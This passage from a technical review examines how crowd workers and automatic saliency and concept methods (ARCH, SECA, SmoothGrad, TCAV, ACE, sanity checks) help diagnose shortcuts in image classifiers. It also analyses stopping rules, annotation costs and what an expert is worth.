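The third model was closer to what a developer would face, because Nawar had not planted any bias in it. It was a popular model that recognises over 100 kinds of scene, and the pictures came from the Scalpel-HS study.

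The satisfaction rates followed a sensible pattern. The model never fully satisfied the mechanism with the highest typicality in any class, and did better on simpler ones. But several of the learned mechanisms were worrying:

| Scene | What the model had learned to use |
|---|---|
| Kindergarten | People or children |
| Classroom | Drawings |
| Hospital room | A bed or walls |
| Dormitory room | A pillow |
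| Conference room | A table, or a table and a chair |

None of these would be enough for a person to identify the scene. There are more than 100 scenes to choose from, many other kinds of room must also contain people, and nearly all contain walls. Nawar calls using the presence of people to identify kindergartens highly insufficient.

The finding about people matches a fault that Sharifi Noorian and colleagues had planted in their own networks. Nawar's model should not have inherited the fault from those networks, since they could recognise only nine kinds of scene. If the shortcut arose without any planting, that supports both studies, because it means Sharifi Noorian and colleagues chose a realistic fault. But Nawar does not name the model, so a reader can't check how its training pictures were distributed.

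It is also unclear how much harm these shortcuts do. ARCH examined only pictures that the model had labelled correctly, so it could show that children were highlighted in kindergartens but not whether the model mistakes other rooms with children for kindergartens. A developer could use ARCH's report to decide which pictures to collect, such as children in living rooms and libraries, but would still have to collect them and check how the model labels them.

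The maps also highlighted children in a few pictures of hospital rooms, yet the model labeled these pictures correctly, which is puzzling if it treats children as a sign of a kindergarten. Nawar suggests that the model responds to some finer difference between the children in the two settings, possibly one that people can't see. In that case further questions wouldn't help, because workers can only name what they notice, and asking about ever finer parts would be very expensive.

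A more ordinary explanation is that weaker evidence, such as a bed rail at the edge of the picture, may have tipped the decision towards "hospital room". A saliency map shows what mattered most and may leave such evidence out. ARCH has no operation that could distinguish this explanation from Nawar's. Editing the picture, for instance by removing the children, and running the model again would distinguish them.

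Without a planted bias, the scene results can't be checked against a known answer, so they are best read as a list of suspicions. Several are specific enough to test, which is more than a developer would get from a test score or a few random saliency maps. It is unknown whether crowd workers would have produced the same list, because the simulator again took its answers from the annotators.

### Where the research went next

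Nawar made ARCH's code public and asked others to test it with real crowd workers and on medical images, but no one seems to have done so. Lorenzo Corti, one of the thesis's supervisors, lists publications up to 2025 in his *Sitemap*, and none is about ARCH. The list includes a 2024 study with 16 clinicians who treat a lung disease, but it examined which explanations doctors need as a patient's care progresses and did not have the clinicians diagnose a model.

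The group has since done more work on language models. In *Supervision*, Corti lists a 2024 thesis on an explanation tool for data scientists who build with language models, and a later one on a toolkit for diagnosing the models. Corti says the current research aims to define and verify both the behaviour people want from vision and language models and the behaviour they observe.

*Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models* (Beekman, 2026) provides the toolkit and keeps the comparison between what a model should know and what it does know. A developer starts with a symptom, an undesirable output that anyone can see, such as an invented fact in a summary. The developer then looks for signs, which take an instrument or special knowledge to detect. One method estimates how much each word of the input contributed to the output. A failure pattern is a recurring combination of symptoms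 and signs.

Beekman's toolkit runs these methods, shows the results of two runs side by side and lets the developer label what they find. The developer, who built or deployed the model, also supplies the expectations and interprets the evidence, which are tasks that ARCH gives to crowd workers.

Eight practitioners tried the toolkit. All of them first ran an ordinary evaluation to get a baseline, and they compared examples, scores and explanations instead of trusting any one of them. According to Beekman, three things kept them from going further: too little guidance on what the methods revealed and what to do about it, little help from the toolkit in moving from one test to the next, and interruptions caused by limits on what the platform could run. In a questionnaire, they rated the toolkit good overall but below average for clarity.

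The sample is small, and the participants were new to the toolkit. Still, they had the same trouble with interpretation that Nawar had tried to remove by paying workers to say what a saliency map shows. Beekman's toolkit gives practitioners more evidence about a model, but they still have to work out what that evidence means.

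## How many workers are needed, of what kind, and at what cost?

ARCH keeps asking workers the same yes/no question until the majority's share of the answers reaches the agreement threshold. The developer also sets the minimum number of workers and can change the default maximum of 250.

Nawar simulated this rule for the operation that checks whether a concept is in the picture. The simulated workers were 70% or 80% accurate and made mistakes independently of one another. The minimum number of workers was 3, 5, 7 or 9, and the threshold ranged from 0.6 to 0.9. Higher thresholds required more workers. At 0.9, with workers who were 80% accurate, Nawar reports that every operation reached the limit of 250. Since less accurate workers could only do worse, Nawar ran no more tests at that threshold.

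### Why a threshold of 0.9 fails

If workers are independent and 80% accurate, the share who give the right answer settles near 80% as more of them reply. Asking more people therefore makes a 90% majority less likely. A question can pass only through luck near the start, for example if the first three workers all agree:

0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.512 + 0.008 = 0.52

With a minimum of three workers, about half of all questions should stop after three answers. If one of the three workers disagrees, the question can next stop at the tenth answer, if nine of the ten agree. In total, about 63% of questions should stop before the limit. Even with a minimum of nine workers, about 38% should stop by the tenth answer. Nawar's result can't be true of single questions if the simulator worked as the thesis describes.

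It does fit whole batches. ARCH gives each worker a task covering a batch of pictures, ten in these simulations, and Nawar's diagram combines the worker counts for all the questions in a task. If each of ten questions has a 63% chance of settling, all ten will settle about 1% of the time (0.63¹⁰). Nearly every task would contain at least one question that reached 250 workers, which is probably what Nawar saw.

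Nawar also reports that the results for the two levels of worker accuracy looked similar, and shows only those for 80%. The similarity is odd, because even at a threshold of 0.8, about 30% of the questions given to workers who are 70% accurate should never reach the threshold, while nearly all of those given to workers who are 80% accurate should reach it, though sometimes slowly.

### Counting the lead

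The share of workers who agree is a poor measure of how strong the evidence is. Suppose the question is whether a picture shows a shark's fin. A worker who is 80% accurate is four times as likely to say "yes" when the fin is there as when it isn't. Each "yes" therefore multiplies the odds that the fin is there by four, and each "no" divides them by four. If the odds were even at the start,

odds in favour of the leading answer = 4^lead

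where the lead is the number of votes by which that answer is ahead. Votes of 3 to 0 and 13 to 10 are equally good evidence, although the shares are 100% and 57%.

A program can use this by stopping when one answer leads by three votes. The odds are then 64 to 1, so the answer is right with probability 64/65, or about 98.5%. Each vote adds an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to the right answer's lead, and the final lead averages 3 × (64/65 − 1/65) = 2.91, so the program needs an average of 2.91/0.6 = 4.85 votes.

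The table shows the calculated performance of both rules with independent workers who are 80% accurate. In this calculation, ARCH's rule starts with three workers and, if it reaches the limit, accepts the majority's answer.

| Stopping rule | Average answers per question | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.6 | 3 | 89.6% |
| Threshold of 0.7 | 4.8 | 97.1% |
| Threshold of 0.8 | About 19 | 98.8% |
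| Threshold of 0.9 | About 95 | 99.2% |
| Lead of three | 4.85 | 98.5% |
| Lead of four | 6.6 | 99.6% |

A vote-share threshold of 0.7 needs about as many answers as a lead of three votes but makes nearly twice as many errors. A lead of four votes is more accurate than a threshold of 0.9 and needs about one-fourteenth as many answers. Nawar acknowledges that a better formula could replace the share of votes, and using the lead instead would be a small change to the program.

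Statisticians have known since the 1940s that the best rule here is to stop once one answer leads the other by a fixed number of votes. Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma (2025), in *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, give a new proof using a coin biased by a known amount towards either heads or tails. Any rule that makes fewer errors than stopping at a fixed lead must toss the coin more often on average. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses the same rule to combine repeated answers from a language model, and finds that the lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The lead required for workers' answers grows in the same way with the number of questions. With 1,000 questions, a lead of three would leave about 15 errors, a lead of four about 4, and a lead of five about 1.

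Accuracy also depends on the starting odds. If only one picture in ten contains a fin, a lead of three for "yes" gives odds of 64 to 9, so the answer is right only 88% of the time. ARCH checks every picture for every concept on a class's list, and many of those concepts will be rare, so a developer might reasonably require a larger lead for "yes" than for "no".

### Hard questions and shared mistakes

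Real workers aren't equally accurate on every question. In *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014), Abraham, Alonso and colleagues analysed 250,000 answers from 3,000 workers to 2,700 multiple-choice questions on Microsoft's internal crowdsourcing platform. They measured how easy each question was by the gap in vote share between its two most popular answers. The gaps were spread almost evenly over a wide range, so no single level of accuracy would describe the questions well.

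This makes the 98.5% figure less reliable. On a hard question that workers get right only 55% of the time, an answer with a lead of three is right about 65% of the time. The program can't identify hard questions beforehand, but it can detect them from workers' answers. *Adaptive Crowdsourcing Algorithms for the Bandit Survey Problem* (2013) simulated asking few workers when they agree and more when they are split. For the same error rate, this needed significantly fewer workers than asking a fixed number every time.

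Abraham and colleagues also compared good and bad workers. The two groups performed similarly on easy questions, but the good workers did much better on hard ones. The researchers therefore designed a rule that treats every question as easy at first and gives more weight to the better workers the longer the workers disagree. In simulations based on the platform's data, this rule did better than giving each worker a fixed weight.

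All these rules fail when workers share a misconception. If 70% of them mistake a wave for a shark's fin, stopping at a lead of three produces the wrong answer about 93% of the time. ARCH's rule has the same problem, and raising the threshold or the lead only increases the program's confidence in the wrong answer. Large studies of workers' answers can miss shared misconceptions when they define the correct answer as the one workers are most likely to give, as Abraham and colleagues do.

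One partial remedy is to estimate how reliable each worker is. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. Their program starts by accepting the majority's answers, then estimates each worker's error rates by comparing the worker with those answers. It uses these rates to recalculate the answers, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. In a simple version with two possible answers, each vote has the weight

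weight = ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

A worker who is 90% accurate gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is 60% accurate gets 0.41, so one good worker outvotes five poor ones. The full method estimates separate error rates for each true answer, so it can also identify a worker who says "yes" to everything and whose "yes" therefore carries no information.

This would help if a few workers confused waves with fins. If most of them did, the program would start from the wrong answers and rate the careful minority as unreliable. Abraham and colleagues point out that such methods are also limited by their assumption that each worker answers many questions with about the same accuracy. ARCH keeps every worker's original answers, so a developer could try the method after a session without paying for new answers.

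To catch a misconception that most workers share, the developer needs to compare their answers with answers from outside the group, usually by mixing in questions that an expert has answered. If workers are right about 80% of the time, the developer could use 50 such questions to estimate their accuracy to within roughly 11 percentage points. If the workers do badly on waves and fins, more votes from the same people won't help.

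### How many pictures, and how much detail

The number of pictures affects the cost as much as the number of workers does. SECA finds the concepts associated with a model's predictions. Balayn and colleagues annotated 800 pictures for their tests of it on fish, vehicles and pedestrians. They used 400 as a reference, drew smaller samples from the other 400 and checked whether SECA reported the same concepts for the samples as for the reference. They did this ten times for each sample size.

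The number of pictures needed depended on how strong an association the developer wanted to find. SECA measures association with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 to 1. With 100 pictures, it recovered the concepts that scored above 0.4. With 200, it recovered at least 90% of those above 0.2, and with 300, nearly all of them. The average error in the scores fell from 0.2 with 20 pictures to 0.026 with 300.

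Weaker concepts remained unreliable even with 400 pictures because, with two classes, a concept passes SECA's chi-square test only if the number of pictures multiplied by V² exceeds 3.84. That takes 97 pictures for a V of 0.2, but 385 for a V of 0.1. Adding pictures also let more weak concepts through by chance, so the share of reported concepts that matched the reference fell from 93% with 200 pictures to 90% with 300.

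These tests show when SECA's output becomes stable, but not necessarily when it becomes correct. The reference came from the same annotators and the same kind of saliency map, so any mistake they made consistently would appear in both the output and the reference. The tasks also had only two or three classes, with roughly 100 to 150 pictures per class. At that rate, a model with 100 classes could need more than 10,000 pictures, although a developer would probably examine only a few classes at a time.

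Balayn and colleagues also tested how detailed the annotations must be, using the fish model with extra training:

| Level of detail | What annotators wrote | Some of the concepts found (V) |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | The animal's name, or "background" | Lobster (0.95), tench (0.92), shark (0.83) |
| Medium | Parts of the animal and broad kinds of background | Tench body (0.89), lobster claw (0.85), blue water (0.75), food (0.46) |
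| Fine | Specific things in the background, such as rice or a face | Face (0.65), grass (0.58), plate (0.35) |

The coarse list is correct but nearly useless, because it doesn't show which backgrounds matter. The medium list is enough to judge whether the model is working sensibly. A developer who wants to collect new pictures needs the fine list, which shows, for example, that the face is the human body part most closely tied to the tench.

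Fine-grained annotations can also mislead. Each part of the shark had a V of about 0.65 or less, which made the animal look less important than the background, at 0.74. Merging the parts into one concept raised its V to 0.83. It makes sense to collect fine annotations and merge them afterwards, because a program can turn "fin" into "shark" but not "shark" into "fin". For colours, extra detail made no useful difference.

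### Crowd workers and trained annotators

The researchers made the annotations in those tests. To see whether crowd workers could do this work instead, Balayn and colleagues hired people in the United Kingdom and the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers needed at least 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 85%. Three workers described each set of ten saliency maps, and a set took 28 minutes on average.

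Most people who finished in under 15 minutes described only one or two simple areas per picture. Those who took longer described 2.8 areas on average. Few of them described everything the map highlighted, but three people together usually did.

For the fish, the crowd found the main biases, including water around the sharks, grass and trees around the tench, and plates under the lobsters. The detailed comparison looks much worse:

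| Level of detail | Crowd's concepts that matched the researchers' | Researchers' concepts that the crowd found | Average error in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 48% | 61% | 0.18 |
| Medium | 53% | 70% | 0.19 |
| Coarse | 57% | 100% | 0.40 |

Balayn and colleagues attribute most of this to differences in vocabulary. Where the researchers wrote "shellfish" and "sauce", workers wrote "oyster", "shrimp", "soup" and "liquid", and the program that matched the two lists counted many of these as different things. The workers actually missed only a few small objects, such as a lemon behind the lobster. Some of their words were better than the researchers', such as those distinguishing a shark's dorsal and caudal fins where the researchers had only "fin".

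That explanation is a convincing defence of the workers, but a developer would still have to deal with the vocabulary. In the invented shark example, water had a V of 0.6. If workers call it "water" in half of the pictures where the map highlights it and "waves" in the other half, and the program fails to merge the words, each gets a V of only 0.35. A weaker concept split in this way could drop below the cut-off of 0.2 and disappear from the results. The average error of 0.18 is nearly as large as the cut-off. It would be worth paying someone for an hour to merge the words by hand.

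The comparison doesn't show how crowd workers differ from experts. The trained annotators weren't specialists in fish, and some crowd workers supplied names of species that they didn't know.

### What a session costs

For Scalpel-HS, Sharifi Noorian and colleagues recruited 300 workers for each of their two tasks, one on what a model should know and one on what its saliency map shows. Each worker earned $1.15, or about $10.25 an hour, which implies just under seven minutes of work. If 300 workers describe 300 pictures once for each task, the session costs

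2 tasks × 300 workers × $1.15 = $690

The paper doesn't make clear whether the same 300 workers covered both of its picture collections. If they did, the cost per collection was $345. Either way, the cost covers only the workers' pay, not the platform's fee, and only one description of each picture per task. No second worker checked for mistakes, but the researchers checked a random sample and were satisfied with it. Three descriptions of each picture would cost $2,070.

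Balayn and colleagues don't report what they paid for SECA's annotations, but the cost can be estimated from the working time. A session with 300 pictures needs 30 sets, each described by three workers who spend 28 minutes apiece, for a total of 42 hours. At the Scalpel-HS rate, this would cost about $430.

ARCH is harder to price because nobody has timed real workers on it. Suppose a session checks 250 pictures for 20 concepts each, or 5,000 questions. Suppose also that each answer takes 15 seconds, because workers sometimes have to draw a box. With a lead of three votes and workers who are 80% accurate, the answers take about 101 hours and cost a little over $1,000. With a threshold of 0.9, they cost about $20,000. These estimates cover only one of the six operations, and the 15 seconds is a guess, but the ratio between the two prices doesn't depend on it.

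A session therefore seems affordable for most companies if the stopping rule is sensible. An engineer who spends a week designing the tasks and reading the results may well cost more than the workers.

### When an expert is worth the price

Nawar found that one expert was enough, but this follows from the fact that the simulated experts answered every yes/no question correctly. Real experts make mistakes and disagree. Dawid and Skene, for example, developed their method for doctors who had assessed the same patients differently.

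Still, the same arithmetic can show what an expert is worth. Suppose an expert is right about 98% of the time and works as fast as a crowd worker, who earns $10.25 an hour. The table shows how many crowd answers are needed to match the accuracy of one expert answer, and the hourly pay at which the expert would cost the same as the crowd.

| Accuracy of crowd workers | Lead required | Average answers | Expert's break-even pay |
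|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 4.85 | $50 an hour |
| 70% | 5 | 12 | $124 an hour |
| 60% | 10 | 48 | $495 an hour |
| 50% | No lead is enough | – | Any price |

Crowd workers are cheaper than an expert for recognising an oven. But untrained workers may be close to guessing when they decide whether a faint shadow on an X-ray is a tumour, and in that case even a highly paid radiologist costs less than the number of workers needed to match the radiologist's accuracy. If most of the workers share a false idea of what a tumour looks like, no number of them can replace the radiologist.

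The published experiments with SECA, Scalpel-HS and ARCH used images of animals, vehicles, pedestrians and rooms, but not medical images, which are the obvious place to test whether expert workers do better. They don't show how accurately crowd workers would describe a saliency map of a scan, or how much more accurate a radiologist would be. A developer would have to measure both in a small trial before choosing whom to hire.

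Few sessions would need experts for every task. Someone with no medical training can see that a map highlights a printed label or the edge of a scan, either of which could indicate a shortcut. Experts are most valuable for listing the features the model should use, because asking more non-experts won't add a feature that only a specialist knows. They are also needed to judge whether an unexpected mechanism is acceptable.

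For the yes/no questions, a program could ask crowd workers first and send an expert only the questions they fail to settle. If workers are 80% accurate and an answer needs a three-vote lead to be accepted, about 5% of questions would still be open after nine answers. Abraham and colleagues found that skill matters mostly on hard questions, which supports this arrangement. However, workers who share a misconception tend to agree quickly, so the expert should also check a random sample of the settled questions.

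## What can automatic saliency tools diagnose alone, and what do workers add?

When workers agree about a saliency map, they establish what the map highlights. The model may still use something else, because the program that drew the map may have drawn it wrongly. A developer who reads the maps without hiring workers runs the same risk.

### How a program decides which pixels matter

An image classifier calculates a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. To find the pixels behind a score, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start with a very simple classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values:

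*S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

Each *x* is the value of a pixel, each *w* is its weight, and *b* is a constant. A pixel with a large weight matters a lot. A neural network's score is far more complicated, but for tiny changes to one picture it behaves much like a weighted sum. The slopes of the score then take the place of the weights, and their sizes make up the map:

importance of pixel *i* = |∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ|

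The slope ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ is how fast the score changes when pixel *i* changes very slightly. A colour pixel has three values, and the map uses the largest of their three slopes. A program computes every slope in one backward pass through the network, a calculation also used in training, so the map is very quick to make and needs no descriptions from people.

Slopes can mislead because they describe only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose a model's score for "kitchen" rises as more of an oven is visible, but levels off once half of it is. In a photograph of the whole oven, the slope is zero, so the oven is dark on the map, even though removing it might change the model's answer.

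Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, mention this problem but set out to fix another one. Raw maps look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the picture. The researchers found that a pixel's slope can vary sharply between copies of a picture that look identical to a person, and suggested that this causes the noise. SmoothGrad, the method that SECA uses, averages the variation away:

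SmoothGrad map = (1/*n*) × sum of the maps for *n* copies of the picture, each with its own random noise

Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values usually gave the best-looking maps, and using more than 50 copies made little difference. A SmoothGrad map therefore takes about 50 times as much computing as a raw one, which is still a small amount.

Nobody knows what the correct saliency map is, so Smilkov and colleagues judged SmoothGrad's maps by eye, partly by whether the highlights fell on the object and not on the background. That standard is awkward for diagnosis, since a model that recognises sharks by the water should produce a map with bright water. SmoothGrad may well do so, but the tidy appearance of its maps is not evidence that it does.

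### From pixels to concepts

A saliency map covers one picture and names nothing. TCAV, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, measures how a concept affects a whole class. To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", it goes through four steps:

1. The developer collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. Thirty pictures per concept were enough in one of the experiments.
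2. The program runs both sets through the network and records the internal values at one layer.
3. It trains a simple classifier to separate the two sets of values. The direction that leads from "random" to "striped" is the concept's vector, *v*.
4. For every picture of a zebra, it calculates whether the zebra score would rise if the internal values moved slightly in that direction.

In symbols, with *h* for the internal values:

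sensitivity = (∂*S*/∂*h*) · *v*

TCAV score = pictures in the class with positive sensitivity / all pictures in the class

If the sensitivity is positive for 90 of 100 zebras, the score is 0.9. Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, produces a vector, so the program repeats the process with different random pictures, typically 500 times. It drops the concept if the scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. The score does not measure the size of the effect, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every picture can still score 1.

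Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The model tended to grade mild cases as moderate, and the TCAV score for the mild grade was fairly high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more serious grade. A doctor who saw the result wanted the model to give the aneurysms less weight. People still chose the concepts and judged the result, much as expert workers would in ARCH, but nobody had to describe a saliency map.

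TCAV can test only concepts that someone has thought of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduces ACE, which finds candidate concepts automatically. ACE takes about 50 pictures of a class and cuts each one up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces. It then groups pieces that produce similar internal values in the model, discards outliers and gives each group a TCAV score.

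The researchers also checked whether the groups mattered by changing pictures and running the model again. The model recovered about 80% of its original accuracy with only the five most important concepts left in, and it misclassified more than 80% of the pictures it had previously classified correctly when those five were removed. This is better evidence of cause than SECA's statistics, although some errors may have occurred because pictures with missing pieces are unusual inputs.

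For "basketball", the most important group of image pieces that ACE identified showed players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues looked at 50 training pictures and found a jersey in 48. ACE had found a likely shortcut that nobody had suggested, but a person still had to recognise the pieces as jerseys and see why they were a problem.

People can see that the pieces in a group belong together, but they often name the group differently. Thirty people spotted an intruder among the pieces with 99% accuracy, but when they described each group in one word, an average of only 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. One developer's name for a group is therefore only one opinion, a weakness that also affected SECA's comparison with ACE.

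*FastCAV* (2025) offers a faster way to compute concept vectors and reports that TCAV and ACE give similar explanations when they use it.

### Searching for failures directly

Other automatic tools look for conditions in which a model fails, rather than for what it relies on. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) presents software that tests vision models on photorealistic simulated scenes. A developer can put the same mug on a desk and then on grass and leave everything else unchanged, which is seldom possible with edited photographs. But someone has to build the scenes and decide what to vary, and a model may respond differently to a simulated kitchen than to a real one.

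A developer with plenty of labelled pictures can instead have a program sort them into groups by the model's internal features and list the groups with the most errors. This is fast and can turn up a group that nobody thought to check, but some groups will look bad by chance. If a model is wrong on 10% of pictures and the program forms 500 groups of 20, five or six groups should have an error rate of at least 30% by chance. The developer needs new pictures to tell which groups the model really does worse on. Like the other methods that start from errors, this one misses cases where the model gives the correct answer for a poor reason.

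### Does the map depend on the model?

A saliency map can't explain a model if it would look the same for any model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top, and redrew the maps. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network to memorise them. Neither network can have learned what identifies a bird, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained network.

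Raw gradient maps and Grad-CAM, which works from the last convolutional layer, passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a model. SmoothGrad's maps changed substantially in the test with shuffled labels.

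Some methods, such as integrated gradients, were harder to classify. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one. Randomisation scrambled the signs of its values, but a person could still make out the bird. A crowd worker shown such a map would probably type "beak" and "wing" whether or not the network had learned anything.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result of the weight test depends on the task. When it used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed. A developer should therefore run the test on the actual model and pictures rather than rely on a published list of good and bad methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to maps from a newer type of network and finds that they change greatly. However, a map that passes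 because it changes with the model can still highlight the wrong thing.

Even a good saliency map helps only if people read it correctly. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, taxis and cucumbers with a caption printed on each, then removed the captions to find out whether each network had relied on the caption or the rest of the picture. Fifty crowd workers tried to work out which it was from two kinds of saliency map, one of them SmoothGrad, seeing four pictures at a time. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

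That result may not count against SECA, which recovered printed text from SmoothGrad maps in a similar test, because the tasks differed. Kim's workers had to weigh the caption against the picture after seeing four examples, whereas SECA's annotators only listed what each map highlighted, and a program compared the classes over hundreds of pictures. SECA may have succeeded because it split up the judgement this way, and perhaps also because its annotators already knew about the text.

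### Which faults show up in a map

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested which kinds of bug saliency maps can reveal. They planted four bugs and compared the maps that up to 15 methods produced. In a separate study, 54 people played the role of quality testers at a company that sells animal-recognition models. Participants saw pictures of dogs with the model's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

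| Planted bug | What the maps showed | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| Each class had its own background, such as sky for birds and bamboo for dogs | The background was highlighted | Lower ratings, but no clear rejection |
| A tenth of the training labels were wrong | Almost no change | Rejected the model because of its wrong predictions |
| Some of the weights had been reset | Almost no change for guided backpropagation and similar methods | Rejected the model because of its wrong predictions |
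| The pictures were of a kind the model had not learned | Maps that looked much like a suitable model's | Rejected the model because of its wrong predictions |

The background bug matters most for human-computation pipelines, and the saliency maps did well on it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with two versions of the ideal map. By the more lenient standard, similarity ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. That version is easier to match because it was adjusted using the method's own output for the background alone. Against a plain mask of the background, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1. The researchers describe the evidence from both standards as similar, which overstates how well those two methods did.

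Participants made limited use of the maps. With SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for the one that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the maps for the background-reliant model did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. For the other bugs, participants relied almost entirely on the predictions.

Judging the model by its labels was sensible, since a visibly wrong label is good evidence of a fault. Adebayo and colleagues add that people might rely more on the saliency maps when they know the subject less well than they know dogs. But checking labels doesn't help when a model gives correct answers for poor reasons, which is when a developer most needs the maps.

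### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Like the participants in that study, a developer with a new model has little reason to suspect any particular shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined this situation directly in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Using X-rays of hands and knees and pictures of dogs, they trained models to rely on one of three planted signals: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

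For each faulty model they also had a sound one that ignored the signal. They then measured how closely a map resembled an ideal map highlighting the tag and nothing else. These are the results for SmoothGrad on pictures with a tag:

| Pictures | Model that relies on the tag | Model that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Dogs | 0.76 | 0.73 |

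SmoothGrad highlights the tag almost as strongly when the model ignores it as when the model uses it, so the reasonably good results in the left-hand column don't show that it can tell the two cases apart. The small differences for knees and dogs are within the margin of error. The measure may exaggerate the similarity, because two maps that are dark nearly everywhere will look alike. The false alarms are a problem for SECA, because its annotators would write "tag" in both cases.

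On pictures without a tag, the maps did not clearly show that a model was faulty. Maps from faulty and sound models differed somewhat, with a similarity of about 0.4 for SmoothGrad, but a developer has no sound model to compare against. The blurred background was hard to detect with any method, even when the researchers knew to look for it. Workers would probably miss it too, since they can only describe what a map makes visible.

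The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model for use. Half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives the participants' median ratings, where 5 means "definitely".

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
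|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, none of the explanations led people to reject the faulty model. People who saw the maps rated it a point lower than people who saw only predictions, but their median rating of 3 meant "not sure". The only group that rejected the faulty model had both a warning and TCAV. This makes sense because TCAV gives a clear answer about the tag, but only if someone includes the tag among the concepts to test. TCAV also produced fewer false alarms than the maps.

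Whether an explanation can expose an unknown signal is still an open question. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure this ability and argues that some explanations may have it.

### Giving developers words as well as maps

Workers could help developers find unsuspected shortcuts by naming whatever a saliency map highlights, which gives the developer a list. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, tested how developers use such a list. They gave 18 practitioners an hour with a model that recognised ten kinds of bird. The interface offered SmoothGrad maps, SECA's concepts and scores, a confusion matrix and a page on the features an expert would look for.

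The researchers planted faults by choosing which pictures to train the model on. Every training picture of a Gila woodpecker included a cactus. The pine grosbeaks were all red males, so the model mistook the yellow females for American goldfinches. Some faults caused visible errors, while others led the model to correct answers for the wrong reasons.

Two thirds of the practitioners found bugs. The average was 3.5 bugs, usually with a sensible remedy, such as splitting the grosbeaks into two classes. This average somewhat overstates the tool's performance, because the researchers raised four specific failures with participants after letting them explore. Few participants thought of faults behind correct answers until prompted. The charts of the results also leave out three very experienced participants who found fewer than two bugs, because their approach didn't fit the tool. No group worked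 with the maps alone, so the study can't show how much SECA's list contributed.

The two kinds of explanation helped participants find different problems. Five participants skimmed the list for the whole model and quickly picked out "cactus" and "water" as odd ways to identify a bird. With maps alone, they would have had to notice the same problem in picture after picture. The list was less useful for rare errors. The model mistook one American goldfinch for a "pine grosbeak" because the lighting made part of the photograph look red, and participants could see this only in the picture itself.

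Both the saliency maps and the concept list also misled some participants. Some formed a theory from a few maps and never checked it. Others assumed that whatever a map highlighted on a correctly labelled bird must be a proper feature, an assumption that hides shortcuts. Some participants who used the list gave weight to a concept that appeared in very few pictures.

Practitioners strongly preferred pictures to words, but used the words to make sense of maps of unfamiliar birds. *Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in a study of 24 people using mock-up explanations. Participants found it easier to connect the pixels to the bird when pointing at part of a map showed the name of that body part, but they did not report understanding the model any better. Part names make a map easier to read, but this is useful only if the map is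 correct.

### Scoring the overlap with a marked region

If people have already marked the relevant part of each picture, a program can compare it with the map and nobody needs to describe anything. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022) do this in *Shared Interest*, using three scores:

region coverage = highlighted pixels inside the region / all pixels in the region

map coverage = highlighted pixels inside the region / all highlighted pixels

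overlap = highlighted pixels inside the region / pixels that are in the region, highlighted or both

Suppose someone has drawn a box of 400 pixels around a tractor. The map highlights 200 pixels, 150 of them in the box. Region coverage is 150/400, or 0.38, map coverage is 150/200, or 0.75, and overlap is 150/450, or 0.33. The model seems to have relied mostly on part of the tractor. Combining the scores with whether the label was correct gives eight patterns:

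| Scores | Correct label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| High overlap | The model used what people would use | The right object, but perhaps an ambiguous label, such as "moped" or "motor scooter" |
| High map coverage, low region coverage | Part of the object was enough, such as a tractor's tyre | Part of the object was not enough |
| High region coverage, low map coverage | The object and its surroundings, such as a tram and its tracks | The surroundings caused confusion, such as a field that turned a lorry into a harvester |
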